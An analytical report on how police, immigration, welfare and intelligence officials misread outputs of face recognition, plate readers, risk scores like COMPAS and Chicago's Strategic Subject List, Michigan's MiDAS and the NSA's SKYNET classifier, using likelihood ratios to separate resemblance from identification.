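The search does not explain all of her 163 days in custody. She spent the first 108 in Tennessee, where court records suggest that part of her detention concerned unrelated probation violations. Fargo police say they didn't know she was in their county's jail until 5 December, but her lawyers say they have seen a 14 July email telling North Dakota officers of her arrest. After her lawyer gave the police her bank records on 12 December, the prosecutor, the judge and the detective took 11 days to agree to drop the charges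 without prejudice, which means prosecutors could bring them again.

### What did "93%" mean in Jacksonville?

Other innocent men besides Nick were arrested after searches by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. In two other cases the search returned a percentage, and the surviving documents show how officials' descriptions of that percentage changed as it passed from one to the next.

In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman, lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Florida, sets out his case against the police. It gives one side of the lawsuit, but it quotes the investigating officer's notes and the application for the arrest warrant.

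The search used FACES, the Pinellas County sheriff's system, which held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. According to McConvey, its operator says that results are never "matches". A Jacksonville sergeant ran the search, and the investigating officer wrote that the sergeant had reported Dillon as "a 93% match on facial features". The warrant application repeated the phrase and presented the resemblance to a judge as an identification, calling Dillon "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology".

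The ACLU argues, correctly for the reasons given in the last section, that a 93% score does not mean a 93% probability that the candidate is the suspect. The warrant application shows that the officer treated a resemblance as an identification, but the documents don't establish whether he did so because he misread the score. Dillon remembers him saying on the phone that he was looking at the mugshot and the surveillance footage and was "convinced it was you". If Dillon's memory is accurate, the officer may have relied on his own comparison of the images as much as on the score.

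He also had information suggesting that Dillon was not the suspect. The restaurant's manager had said the suspect was a regular customer. Dillon told the officer that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. A search of plate-reader records found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county over three days. The plate search is weak evidence, because Dillon could have travelled in someone else's car, but a man who lives 300 miles away is unlikely to be a regular customer. The ACLU says the warrant application omitted all of this information.

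The other man is Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina. In April 2025, a man sold a stolen car to a buyer he had met in a Jacksonville supermarket car park, and a search of the surveillance footage returned Richardson as an "85% match". His employer's time cards later proved that Richardson was nearly 400 miles away at the time. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that he was held for 33 days in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville.

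Richardson's wife says an officer told her that the 85% figure was the reason for the charge, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. The officer's statement would be direct evidence of a misreading, but it comes from a family member's account of the conversation. The sheriff's office denies that the search was the deciding factor and points to two witnesses, the buyer and his brother, who had spent about half an hour with the seller and each picked Richardson out of a photo line-up. Prosecutors treated the score as separate evidence, saying that the 85% match and the two identifications together amounted to probable cause.

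The sheriff's office's written statement in Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* is a better indication of how the office understands its scores. It defines the similarity score as "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are". The score does measure how similar the patterns are, but it isn't a probability. An officer trained on this definition could understandably take 85% as the chance that the two faces belong to the same man. When the station asked what percentage investigators needed before pursuing a lead, the office had no answer ready.

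The sheriff, T.K. Waters, seems to understand the limits of a face search. In 2025 he said he would probably throw out of his office anyone who offered him a face recognition hit as probable cause, and that there "better be a lot more that goes along with that". In both cases his office could reply that it had more, because a witness had picked the man out of a line-up.

### How a lookalike taints a line-up

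In a photo line-up, a witness sees a picture of the suspect among pictures of people the police know to be innocent, called fillers. The procedure is supposed to test whether the suspect matches the witness's memory of the culprit. If the suspect is innocent and looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, a witness who picks somebody from six pictures will choose him about one time in six.

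A face search undermines the lineup that follows it. The program chose the suspect because he resembles the culprit, or at least the culprit's image. The police then choose fillers who resemble the suspect, so, as the ACLU points out, the fillers will usually look less like the culprit than the suspect does. An honest witness with a fairly good memory will then tend to pick the suspect, even if he is innocent.

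Likelihood ratios show how much weaker a witness's identification is as evidence when an innocent suspect would resemble the culprit. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 80% of the time when he is in the line-up. If she would pick an innocent suspect only one time in six, her choice has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / (1/6) = 4.8. If she would pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3. In the search of ten million records, each candidate had about a 4.5% chance of being the culprit. The table starts from that probability and assumes that the witnesses choose independently.

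| If the suspect is innocent, he is | Chance of guilt before the line-up | After one witness picks him | After two witnesses pick him |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more like the culprit than the fillers | 4.5% | 19% | 52% |
| A lookalike whom witnesses pick 60% of the time | 4.5% | 6% | 8% |

The figures are invented, but they show how two sincere witnesses can add so little. A detective who treats the line-ups as independent evidence is relying on the upper row when the lower one applies. This is also an informational mismatch, though the output comes from a person. The witness reports which picture looks most like the man she remembers, and the detective takes this as confirmation that the program found the right man.

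The ACLU goes further and claims that the witness's choice "merely repeats" the algorithm's error. That would be true only if she were as likely to pick the lookalike as the culprit, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. Someone who has spent half an hour with a car seller may notice differences that a program working from supermarket footage would miss, so the Jacksonville sheriff's reply has some merit, although both witnesses in Richardson's case were wrong.

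The witness in Dillon's case was the restaurant's manager, who had been busy that night and saw the line-up more than two months later. She wrote that she was "100% percent sure". The police never showed the child any photographs.

### How many cases are there?

By June 2026, the ACLU had counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face recognition results. In more than half of them, a witness had picked the wrong person from a photo line-up. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a group that studies police practice, gave a count of at least 16 in September, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which summarises a Fox News report.

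The true number is probably higher. Cases can take years to surface. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma in June 2021, and the public first heard of it in April 2026. The ACLU's Nathan Freed Wessler says that some police deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI, in which case a defendant may never learn of the search. People who plead guilty to crimes they didn't commit are also unlikely to be counted.

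The count also can't be turned into an error rate. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, and the ACLU alleges that its operator doesn't audit the results. Without knowing how many searches led to arrests, and how many of those arrests were sound, we can't tell whether 15 represents a rare failure or a common one that rarely comes to light. The line-up figure has a similar problem, because when a witness says that a lookalike isn't the man, there is usually no arrest and so no case to count.

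The category also covers only arrests that followed incorrect results. It would exclude Nick, whose result was correct, and might exclude Lipps, depending on whose face was on the card. A list of misidentifications will miss cases in which the program's result was correct but the police misunderstood what it showed.

### Mobile Fortify and immigration status

Immigration officers need to establish a person's legal status, which a face doesn't show. Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph someone's face or scan their fingerprints and compare them with government records. Even if the app finds the right record, the officer still has to trust that it is accurate and up to date. Someone who became a citizen after their immigration record was last updated could be matched to it correctly and still be wrongly detained.

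404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that ICE has told lawmakers its facial recognition app gives a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status, and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate. The article also reports that a Customs and Border Protection official testified about a woman whom officers detained during a 2025 raid in Oregon. Officers scanned her face, and the app returned two different names, both wrong.

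The Oregon scans are evidence of wrong outputs. On their own, they don't show that anyone misread an output, since that depends on what the officers did with the names. They do undermine ICE's claim, because an app that gives one woman two different names must have been wrong at least once. An officer could know this without finding out who she was. If the officers had stopped after one scan, they would have had a single name and no sign of an error.

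ICE's claim is better evidence of a misreading, because its parent department, Homeland Security, describes the app differently in its own documents. According to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*, the department's 2025 inventory of its AI systems describes the app as comparing faces with millions of records and returning possible matches, with names and dates of birth. Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* reproduces a passage from a privacy analysis by the department, quoted in a lawsuit, which states that agents don't know a person's citizenship when they first meet him and use the app to determine or verify his identity.

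Going by these documents, the app's output is a possible identity. ICE presented it to lawmakers as a definitive status, which treats a resemblance as proof of identity and the identity as proof of status. If 404 Media reports the claim accurately, this is a misreading at the level of policy. Agents on the street may not share it. An agent might treat the name as a lead and ask for papers, but would have little reason to if told to trust the app over a birth certificate.

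The department has said that the app does not violate the Constitution, according to Dnews' *Πώς η ICE συλλαμβάνει κόσμο με αναγνώριση προσώπου στο κινητό*, a Greek news report. That defence does not address whether the app is accurate. Illinois and Chicago sued the department on 12 January 2026, alleging that it had used the app more than 100,000 times in the field since about June 2025. Their main argument, as Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* explains, is that Congress authorised such checks at the border and the department has moved them onto city streets without authority. A court could accept that argument without deciding how often the app names the wrong person, which is the question that matters here.

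### ELITE's address score

Another ICE app, ELITE, is easier to mistake for a system that scores people. It plots people on a map and gives a score from 0 to 100, which its user guide describes as confidence in an address. A high score therefore means the person probably lives at that address, and has no bearing on whether they are in the country unlawfully. A naturalised citizen who has lived in one house for 20 years could well score higher than a man with a deportation order who moves every month.

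The number is easy to misread because it looks like a percentage, appears beside a person's name, and comes from an app meant to help find people to arrest. The best evidence on whether anyone did misread it comes from *M-J-M-A- v. Wamsley*, a case about arrests without warrants in Oregon. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the testimony and the opinion of 27 February 2026, in which Judge Mustafa Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction.

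An officer described ELITE as "kind of like Google Maps", with pins for people who have an "immigration nexus". Other testimony showed that this phrase can cover any earlier contact with the immigration authorities, so it includes people who came lawfully and later became citizens. Officers also testified that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate".

The testimony supports the criticism that officers used the app to find areas where many people had an immigration nexus and then looked for people to stop. One officer called an apartment complex "target rich" because several vehicles there had owners with an immigration or criminal nexus. The testimony does not show an officer mistaking confidence in an address for probability of unlawful status. If anything, the remark about accuracy is evidence against this, because people who believe their leads are poor are not being misled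 by high scores. The remark may mean that the scores are badly calibrated, or that officers distrust them regardless of calibration.

A misreading is more plausible with the label than with the score. An officer who took "immigration nexus" to mean "probably deportable" would have misunderstood it, but the officers who testified could explain how broad the term was, so they at least understood it. The judge's main finding, on the grounds for detention, was that ICE had probably made arrests without assessing, as the law requires, whether each person was likely to escape before officers could get a warrant. ELITE produces no number that measures that likelihood, and there is no sign that anybody thought it did.

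### Matching plates and names

The Oregon officers did make one inference of the kind that went wrong for Nick. In Woodburn, they saw a man get into a white van, looked up its number plate and found that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving it. The registration identified the van's owner, but not its driver. To check whether they were the same person, the officers might have needed only to compare the driver with a photograph of the owner.

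In Aurora, Colorado, the error came even earlier in the process. On 2 August 2020, police stopped Brittney Gilliam, who was out with four girls from her family, the youngest aged six. Officers drew their guns, ordered the group onto the ground in a car park and handcuffed some of the children. A plate reader had linked Gilliam's car to a stolen vehicle. The stolen vehicle was a motorcycle whose Montana plate had the same characters as the Colorado plate on Gilliam's SUV.

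The plate reader read the characters correctly. But plate numbers are unique only within a state, so two plates with the same characters can belong to different vehicles, and the police took the match as identifying the car. There is good evidence that the officers misread the alert, because treating the car as stolen makes sense only if they thought the alert referred to it. They could have caught the error without any statistics, since the alert was for a motorcycle and they were following an SUV. However, police said somebody had reported the SUV itself stolen earlier that year, which may have made the alert more believable. Aurora agreed in 2024 to pay $1.9 million to settle the family's lawsuit.

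The US Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned matches between names. Nobody detained Sergio Ramirez, but his case, unlike most of the others, includes a clear account of what the user took the output to mean. In 2011 he tried to buy a car in California, and the dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion. The report carried an alert that his name matched a name on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The salesman told him that the dealership wouldn't sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list", and his wife bought the car instead.

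TransUnion's software compared only first and last names, although the credit bureau also had dates of birth, and many law-abiding people share a name with somebody on the list. The names did match, but the salesman took the alert to mean that the man himself was on the list. TransUnion made much the same distinction in its defence, arguing that the alerts were at most misleading and not literally false.

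The court rejected the defence, reasoning that the harm of being labelled a "potential terrorist" is close to the harm of being labelled a terrorist. TransUnion had sent businesses the alerts on 1,853 people in the lawsuit, and the court allowed those people to seek damages over the company's careless matching. Another 6,332 people had the same kind of alert in their files, but there was no proof that TransUnion had sent it to anyone. By five votes to four, the court held that they had suffered no concrete harm and could not sue for damages.

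## When is a risk score read as evidence of wrongdoing?

Unlike a face search or a name match, which is used to identify someone, a risk score is about what may happen to a person or what he may do. It usually measures how often an event later appeared in the records of people with similar histories. The official who receives it often wants to know something else, such as whether this man is a criminal or fired the gun last night.

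### Arrest read as crime

COMPAS, from Northpointe (now equivant), is the best known risk assessment tool that courts use. *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (Jorgensen 2021) lists Michigan, Wyoming, Wisconsin and California among the states that used it for decisions on bail, sentencing and parole.

Developers can't train a program on crimes, because nobody has a complete record of who committed them. Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) explains that most crimes go unreported and most never lead to an arrest. In 2017, American police forces cleared 45.6% of violent offences and 17.6% of property offences by arrest. Most tools therefore use arrest as a proxy for crime. The developers of COMPAS, for example, counted new arrests within two years.

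In an invented example of this effect on the score, two districts have 1,000 people each, and 400 people in each district will commit one burglary apiece. The districts differ only in how many burglars the police catch.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People who commit a burglary | 400 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Share of burglars the police arrest | 10% | 25% |
| People arrested | 40 | 100 |
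| Average score from a calibrated tool | 0.04 | 0.10 |

People in the two districts behave identically, but the southerners' average score is two and a half times as high. If everyone scored their district's average, a court that refused bail to anyone above 0.08 would hold all the southerners and release all the northerners. A judge who read the score as the chance of a new crime would underestimate the risk in both districts, where it is actually 40%, and would see a difference between them that doesn't exist. The gap can also reinforce itself, because after a few years the southerners have longer arrest records, and a tool that counts previous arrests will score them higher even without data on where they live.

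How well the example fits real life depends on the offence. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it far more often. For murder and robbery, the Black arrest rate in 2017 was about seven times the white rate, and some researchers attribute part of that gap to differences in offending. Mayson takes no position on whether they are right, but argues that distorted policing and real differences in offending call for different remedies. If policing distorts the data and nobody can correct them, they shouldn't be used to assess risk. If the data are sound, the tool may be worth keeping, and the law should change how it responds to risk. She doubts that going back to unaided judges would help, because a judge's guess also rests on a record of past arrests.

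The output measured the chance of an arrest, which answers the first of the three questions. It's harder to say what users took it to mean, or whose mistake it was. According to Mayson, most of these tools "purport to predict future crime", and she cites two others described as predicting "recidivism" and "new criminal activity". A judge who believes such a description has read the output as its makers intended, so the label is at fault rather than the judge. Even ProPublica's 2016 investigation, which made COMPAS famous by arguing that it was biased against Black defendants, called it software "to predict future criminals". In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, subject to written warnings, but the ruling doesn't show how judges understand the scores.

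### Why decile 8 does not mean 80%

COMPAS reports risk as a decile from 1 to 10. The developers compute raw scores for a large comparison population, called the norm group, then sort those scores from lowest to highest and cut the list into ten equal parts. A defendant in decile 8 has a raw score higher than about 70% of the norm group and lower than about 20% of it. The decile is a rank, and the procedure does not take into account how many people in each part were later arrested.

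Suppose police rearrest 30% of a norm group within two years, and the rate climbs steadily from 8% in decile 1 to 59% in decile 10. Decile 8 might then have a rearrest rate of 42%. In a place where police make a third as many arrests, the same people, ranked in the same order, would have a rate of 14% in decile 8. A person's decile also depends on the norm group. The same man might fall in decile 8 among everyone arrested in a county and in decile 5 among state prisoners.

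Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini note in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) that even a classifier's raw score "is not necessarily formally a probability". A decile is further from a probability because it keeps only the order of the raw scores. A judge can use deciles to conclude that one defendant scores higher than another, but to get a probability she would need the observed arrest rate for that decile in a population similar to the defendants she sees.

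### Chicago's list of victims and suspects

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department put 426 people on its Strategic Subject List. The model behind the list, built by the Illinois Institute of Technology, estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim. The pilot version had two inputs, both taken from arrest records. The first was the number of people arrested with the subject who later died by homicide. The second was the number of such victims among people arrested with any of the subject's co-arrestees. Neither input recorded any violence by the subject.

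The police called the people on the list "persons of interest" and let district commanders decide what to do about them. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation. The department would not choose the names at random, so the researchers needed another way to find comparable people who weren't on the list. They could do this because each district was meant to contribute its top 20 scorers and headquarters staff could overrule the model, so the list was not simply the city's highest scorers.

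The comparison group came from 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim. The researchers weighted them to resemble the listed people in age, arrests and earlier contact with the police, which left a group equivalent to 273 people. They then adjusted for two measures on which the groups still differed, including the risk score.

Over the next year, the listed people were no less likely than the matched comparison group to be shot or killed, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. Arrest for a shooting was the only one of the five outcomes to show a clear effect, and that estimate is based on nine arrests among the listed people and five in the comparison group. Given the standard error, the true multiple could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 6.7.

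The police's explanation to Saunders and colleagues was that, when there was a shooting, they looked at the people on the list as possible suspects. The researchers found no sign that the list had instead provoked more shootings, though they lacked the date of the shooting for four of the nine arrests. When the study appeared, Chicago magazine pointed out that the police superintendent, Eddie Johnson, had denied that officers were using the list to target people for arrest.

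If the police's explanation is right, detectives looked for possible killers using an estimate of who was at risk of being killed. That is fairly good evidence of a misreading, though not conclusive. Victims and perpetrators of gun violence are often the same people, so a detective who knew what the model measured might still have started with the list. But the list would have been little help. During the year, 29 of the 426 people on it were shot or arrested for a shooting. Only nine were arrested, so at least 20 were victims. A listed person was more than twice as likely to be shot as to be arrested for shooting someone. The chance of such an arrest was about 2% for the whole year, and far lower for any one shooting.

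Later versions of the model built the confusion into their output by estimating the chance that someone would become a "party to violence" within 18 months, meaning either the victim or the offender in a shooting. Suppose two men each have a 30% chance of this. The first has a 28% chance of being shot and a 2% chance of shooting somebody, and the second has the reverse. They get the same score, even though the first needs protection and the second is someone other people need protection from. Having been shot before was one of the factors that raised a person's score.

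By 2017 the public version of the list gave 398,684 people a score from 0 to 500, according to DNAinfo (2017). A police spokesman described the 1,400 or so who scored at least 480 as the most likely to become "a suspect or victim of gun violence". Johnson was less careful when he said, apparently of the city's violence, "We know who's driving it. We have a strategic subject list." He then explained that the list showed likely victims as well as likely perpetrators. A person is not driving the violence just because they are likely to be shot.

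The best evidence of misreading comes from interviews with officers reported in the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). One district commander estimated that about 95% of the people with a score were gang members or associates. An intelligence officer thought all of them were gang members. The department's own data listed 16.3% as confirmed members. The gap is very large, even allowing for the commander's inclusion of associates. Everyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, including people arrested for minor, non-violent offences, so having a score showed only that a person had an arrest record.

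These officers had little chance to learn what the scores meant. The only training material for commanders described the third version of the model, although the fifth was in use, and two commanders knew of no formal training. Every sworn officer could see the scores. From 2015, officers also copied them into arrest reports, which other agencies could read. Staff at those agencies said they had received no guidance on how to interpret the scores.

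District commanders could use the scores as one of ten criteria for choosing people for tougher prosecution. A high score could also lead to a "custom notification", which was supposed to connect people at risk with social services but could result in harsher charges if they were arrested again.

Chicago's model also counted arrests as crimes. If police arrested a man for a weapons offence and a court acquitted him, the arrest still raised his score. The Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended counting arrests that led to convictions differently from those that did not, and stating whether a score refers to victims, offenders or both.

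Some outputs were wrong regardless of how anyone read them. The department didn't update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and some records showed crimes committed after the supposed offender had died. Accounts of who was on the list still conflict. Upturn (2017), a research group, found 127,513 people in the public data who had never been arrested or shot, about 90,000 of them rated "high risk". The inspector general reported that every scored person had been arrested. That account is probably more accurate, because the office could examine the department's internal data and the public file may have left out some arrests.

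The department shut the program down on 1 November 2019.

### London's Gangs Matrix

London's police made a similar list without a statistical model. The Gangs Violence Matrix, set up in 2012, graded people as red, amber or green. According to the Metropolitan Police, the colour showed "the level of risk (victim) or harm (offenders)" that a person presented. The force shared the matrix with local councils, probation services, and health and education bodies. Staff there could not have told from an amber grade whether a boy was likely to cause harm or suffer it, but the word "gangs" in the title suggested that he was likely to cause it.

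In 2018 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found the Metropolitan Police's use of its Gangs Matrix unlawful, partly because it "didn't properly distinguish between victims of crime and offenders". According to Amnesty International, which had campaigned against the matrix, 40% of the people on it had a harm score of zero and 75% had been victims of violence (reported in Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws*). Privacy International's *UK Information Commissioner issues enforcement notice against Metropolitan Police Gangs Violence Matrix* reports that the regulator also found people with a zero score on informal lists that officers kept on their own hard drives.

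This finding answers the first question by showing that the record mixed two quantities. The second remains open because the finding doesn't identify an official who mistook a victim for an offender. Nothing comparable to the Chicago interviews exists for London, so the case is better evidence of a badly specified output than of a misreading.

The regulator later accepted that the police had complied with its notice, after they removed 374 people from the matrix, Local Government Lawyer reports. Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix* reports that in 2022 the force removed more than 1,100 others and promised a complete redesign while facing a legal challenge from the campaign group Liberty. The force stopped using the matrix on 13 February 2024 and set 13 February 2025 as the date for destroying its data.

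The Violence Harm Assessment, which replaced the matrix, gives people points for various offences. People stay on it for a limited time, and the police don't share it with other agencies. Ffrench and Whitfield, who have advised people on challenging their inclusion in the old matrix, still call the new tool discriminatory, because figures from May 2024 show that 67% of the people on it were Black. Scoring people on offences should stop police from grading a victim as an offender. But if the tool counts offences that no court has confirmed, it will repeat the mistake of treating arrests as crimes.

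### A discrepancy read as fraud

Unlike the systems in the Chicago and London cases, where a person had to act on a score before it led to harm, a program in Michigan could act on its own for almost two years. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' statements to the agency with employers' reports and flagged differences.

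Some of the differences came from how MiDAS calculated weekly wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week, and MiDAS could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and truthfully claimed benefits for the other seven. Spread evenly, her wages come to $500 a week, so she would appear to have earned $500 in each week for which she reported no earnings.

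MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, which asked among other things whether she had intentionally given false information. If she didn't reply within ten days, the program could find her guilty of fraud. Many of these questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they were back at work. A claimant found guilty could have to repay the disputed benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount.

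The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the program had made without human involvement, and concluded that 93% were wrong. This is a rate per finding, like the rate per alert in the Australian face recognition trial, so it doesn't show what share of all claimants the program accused. Some of the people wrongly accused of fraud may still have been overpaid, because fraud requires intent and an overpayment can be a mistake.

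This case fits Danks and London's original idea more closely than any other in the field. One part of the system produced a difference between two records, and another part treated it as evidence of dishonesty. We know this because the rule was written into the program. Averaging could also make the difference wrong, but fixing that would not have been enough, since even a real discrepancy can be an honest mistake. A missing reply to the questionnaire added little evidence. If honest people who had moved on ignored the questionnaire as often as dishonest people did, a missing reply had a likelihood ratio of 1.

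The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action by people the agency had wrongly accused.

### Does a group frequency say anything about one person?

Even if a tool has the right label and good data, and everyone reads it correctly, its score still measures how often something happened to other people who resemble the defendant in certain ways. Some lawyers and philosophers object that acting on such a number makes it a "crime to belong to a reference class", a phrase Jorgensen quotes.

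A frequency can inform a judgment about an individual, though one version of the objection denies this. If 42% of people in a decile are rearrested, and a judge knows nothing else about the man before her, an estimate of 42% will serve her better over many cases than 5% or 90%. Testimony depends on frequencies too, since we trust a witness partly because witnesses in her position are usually right. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has observed that actuarial methods can tailor a sentence to a person's features more closely than broad sentencing categories do, so the objection isn't really that statistics are too general.

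A better version starts from the fact that each person belongs to many groups. A man on Chicago's pilot list belonged to a group of 426, of whom 0.7% died by homicide within a year. He was also one of about 873,000 people with arrest records, of whom about 0.04% did. Both frequencies are correct, and one is nearly 20 times the other. The usual advice is to use the narrowest group with reliable data, which here means the list, but its figure is imprecise because it is based on only three deaths. Adding more features soon narrows the group to the man himself, and a frequency can't be calculated for one person's risk. The number therefore depends partly on which features somebody chose to record, which is a good reason to call it an estimate about people like him and not a property he has.

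The stronger objection is moral. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that detaining someone because of an actuarial prediction, however accurate, is unjust because it denies him equal respect as an individual. Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, grants that we might think it "very likely" that a member of a high-risk group will offend, but argues that the state must presume him harmless until his own conduct shows otherwise. An American appeals court reasoned similarly in *United States v. Shonubi*, a case about a heroin smuggler whose sentence depended partly on how much other smugglers had carried. The court required evidence that "points specifically to" conduct for which the defendant was responsible.

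Jorgensen describes a further argument that explains why the same number might justify one action and not another. Before harming someone, we need a belief that is both probable and resilient, meaning that new information would be unlikely to overturn it. A belief based only on a frequency is fragile because a time card or a phone record can overturn it at once, as happened with the men wrongly arrested in Jacksonville. The more serious the harm, the more resilient the belief has to be, so a frequency might be enough to justify offering a man help but not arresting him.

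Duff's presumption lapses once a court has convicted someone, so it gives no reason to keep risk scores out of sentencing, where courts have used COMPAS. Jorgensen wants a rule that still applies there. She would allow predictive tools only if people can know which facts count against them and can deliberately avoid them, and if any burdens they can't avoid are fairly shared or outweighed by benefits to the same people. She concludes that this rules out most uses in bail and street crime, though it might permit some against white-collar crime. A drawback of the rule is that it excludes age, which nobody chooses but which strongly affected the score in Chicago's later models.

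Those models also counted how often someone had been shot. Using that count to offer a man protection could pass her test because he benefits, but using it to suspect him fails because it burdens him further for something another person did to him.

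## What has been documented in military and intelligence targeting?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies also score people, and misreading a score can be fatal. The evidence is thinner than for policing because most of it comes from leaked documents and anonymous officials. The best documented case is SKYNET, a programme in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) scored phones in Pakistan by how closely their use resembled al-Qaeda couriers' phone use.

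### How SKYNET scored phones

The main source is NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides from June 2012 leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The analysts started with a handful of phones they believed were used by couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. To test whether phone records could reveal others that "behave similarly", they searched about 55 million "selectors" seen in Pakistan. Each selector was a phone number paired with the identity number on a SIM card, so it identified a phone account rather than a person. Some people have several accounts, and others share one.

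The analysts described each phone by 80 features drawn from metadata, which records when, where and with whom a phone makes contact but not what anyone says. The couriers' phones, for example, connected to more cell sites than a typical phone, because couriers travel more. A second set of NSA slides lists other behaviour the programme looked for, including only receiving calls, frequently changing SIM cards or handsets, visiting airports and taking overnight trips.

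The analysts' best classifier was a random forest, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone connected to more than 30 cell sites in a week, and a program learns the questions from a random portion of the data. Each tree classifies the phone as a courier's or not, and the score is usually the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. A score of 0.8 would mean that 80% of the trees did so, not that the phone had an 80% chance of belonging to a courier.

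The analysts had only seven known couriers' phones to learn from. They held out one phone at a time, trained the classifier on the other six and on 100,000 random phones whose users they assumed were innocent, and checked whether it could identify the one held out. They reported the false alarm rate at the threshold where the classifier missed half the couriers. The last column of the table applies each rate to all 55 million phones.

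| Classifier | False alarm rate | False alarms among 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the couriers' average behaviour | 20% | 11,000,000 |
| Random forest trained on the known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra phones taken from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 4,400 |

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gives the 99,000 figure, but the slides also include the later result, with a false alarm rate about 22 times lower. Neither figure shows what share of the flagged phones belonged to couriers. By Bayes' rule, that share depends on how many couriers there were, which isn't in the slides. If 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the classifier would find 50 of them. About one flagged phone in 2,000 would be a courier's at the higher false alarm rate, and about one in 90 at the lower rate.

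### Can the error rates be trusted?

Seven phones are too few to measure a miss rate. If a classifier misses three or four of seven, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 90%. The lower false alarm rate is also imprecise, since 0.008% of 100,000 test phones is only eight.

Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group quoted in Popular Science, made a more serious criticism. He said the NSA's assessment would be worthless if it had tested the classifier on the same records it used for training. The NSA held out the couriers' phones, but the slides don't show whether it also held out the ordinary phones. A random forest trained on a phone labeled innocent will rarely flag that phone in a test, so if the analysts reused the ordinary phones, the classifier would produce more false alarms in practice than the table suggests.

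The improvement to 0.008% also came from a looser training label. The analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. A number in such a report could belong to a courier, his brother or someone he had rung once. Because the analysts chose the phones partly for their travel, the classifier was also learning which journeys analysts find interesting.

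The analysts' evidence that the classifier worked outside the test has a similar weakness. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", meaning that the NSA had them under surveillance. A random selection of 500 phones would have included 0.64 on average, about 33 times fewer. The analysts concluded that they were on the right track, though they called the result only "hopefully indicative". But the NSA watches people for many reasons. According to The Intercept (2015), the visible part of the list included members of the Taliban and of Pakistan's own intelligence service, and somebody described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The result shows that the classifier could find phones of the sort the NSA already watched, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier could find couriers.

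### The journalist who scored highest

The slides' main example is Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore is described as "PROB" his, which The Intercept takes to mean "probably". The slide calls him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera.

Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and his work required him to meet militants. Letters from bin Laden's compound support his account. In one, bin Laden discussed a documentary Zaidan was planning and told his deputies not to get involved in how it was run, which suggests that he did not see Zaidan as a subordinate.

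If Zaidan is telling the truth, his high score may still have been correct. It measured how closely his phone use resembled a courier's, and a reporter who travels to meet al-Qaeda's leaders will probably use his phone much as their couriers do. The score can distinguish a courier from a shopkeeper who never leaves Lahore, but it is much worse at distinguishing one from a reporter who visits the same people. Its likelihood ratio for courier versus reporter may therefore be close to 1.

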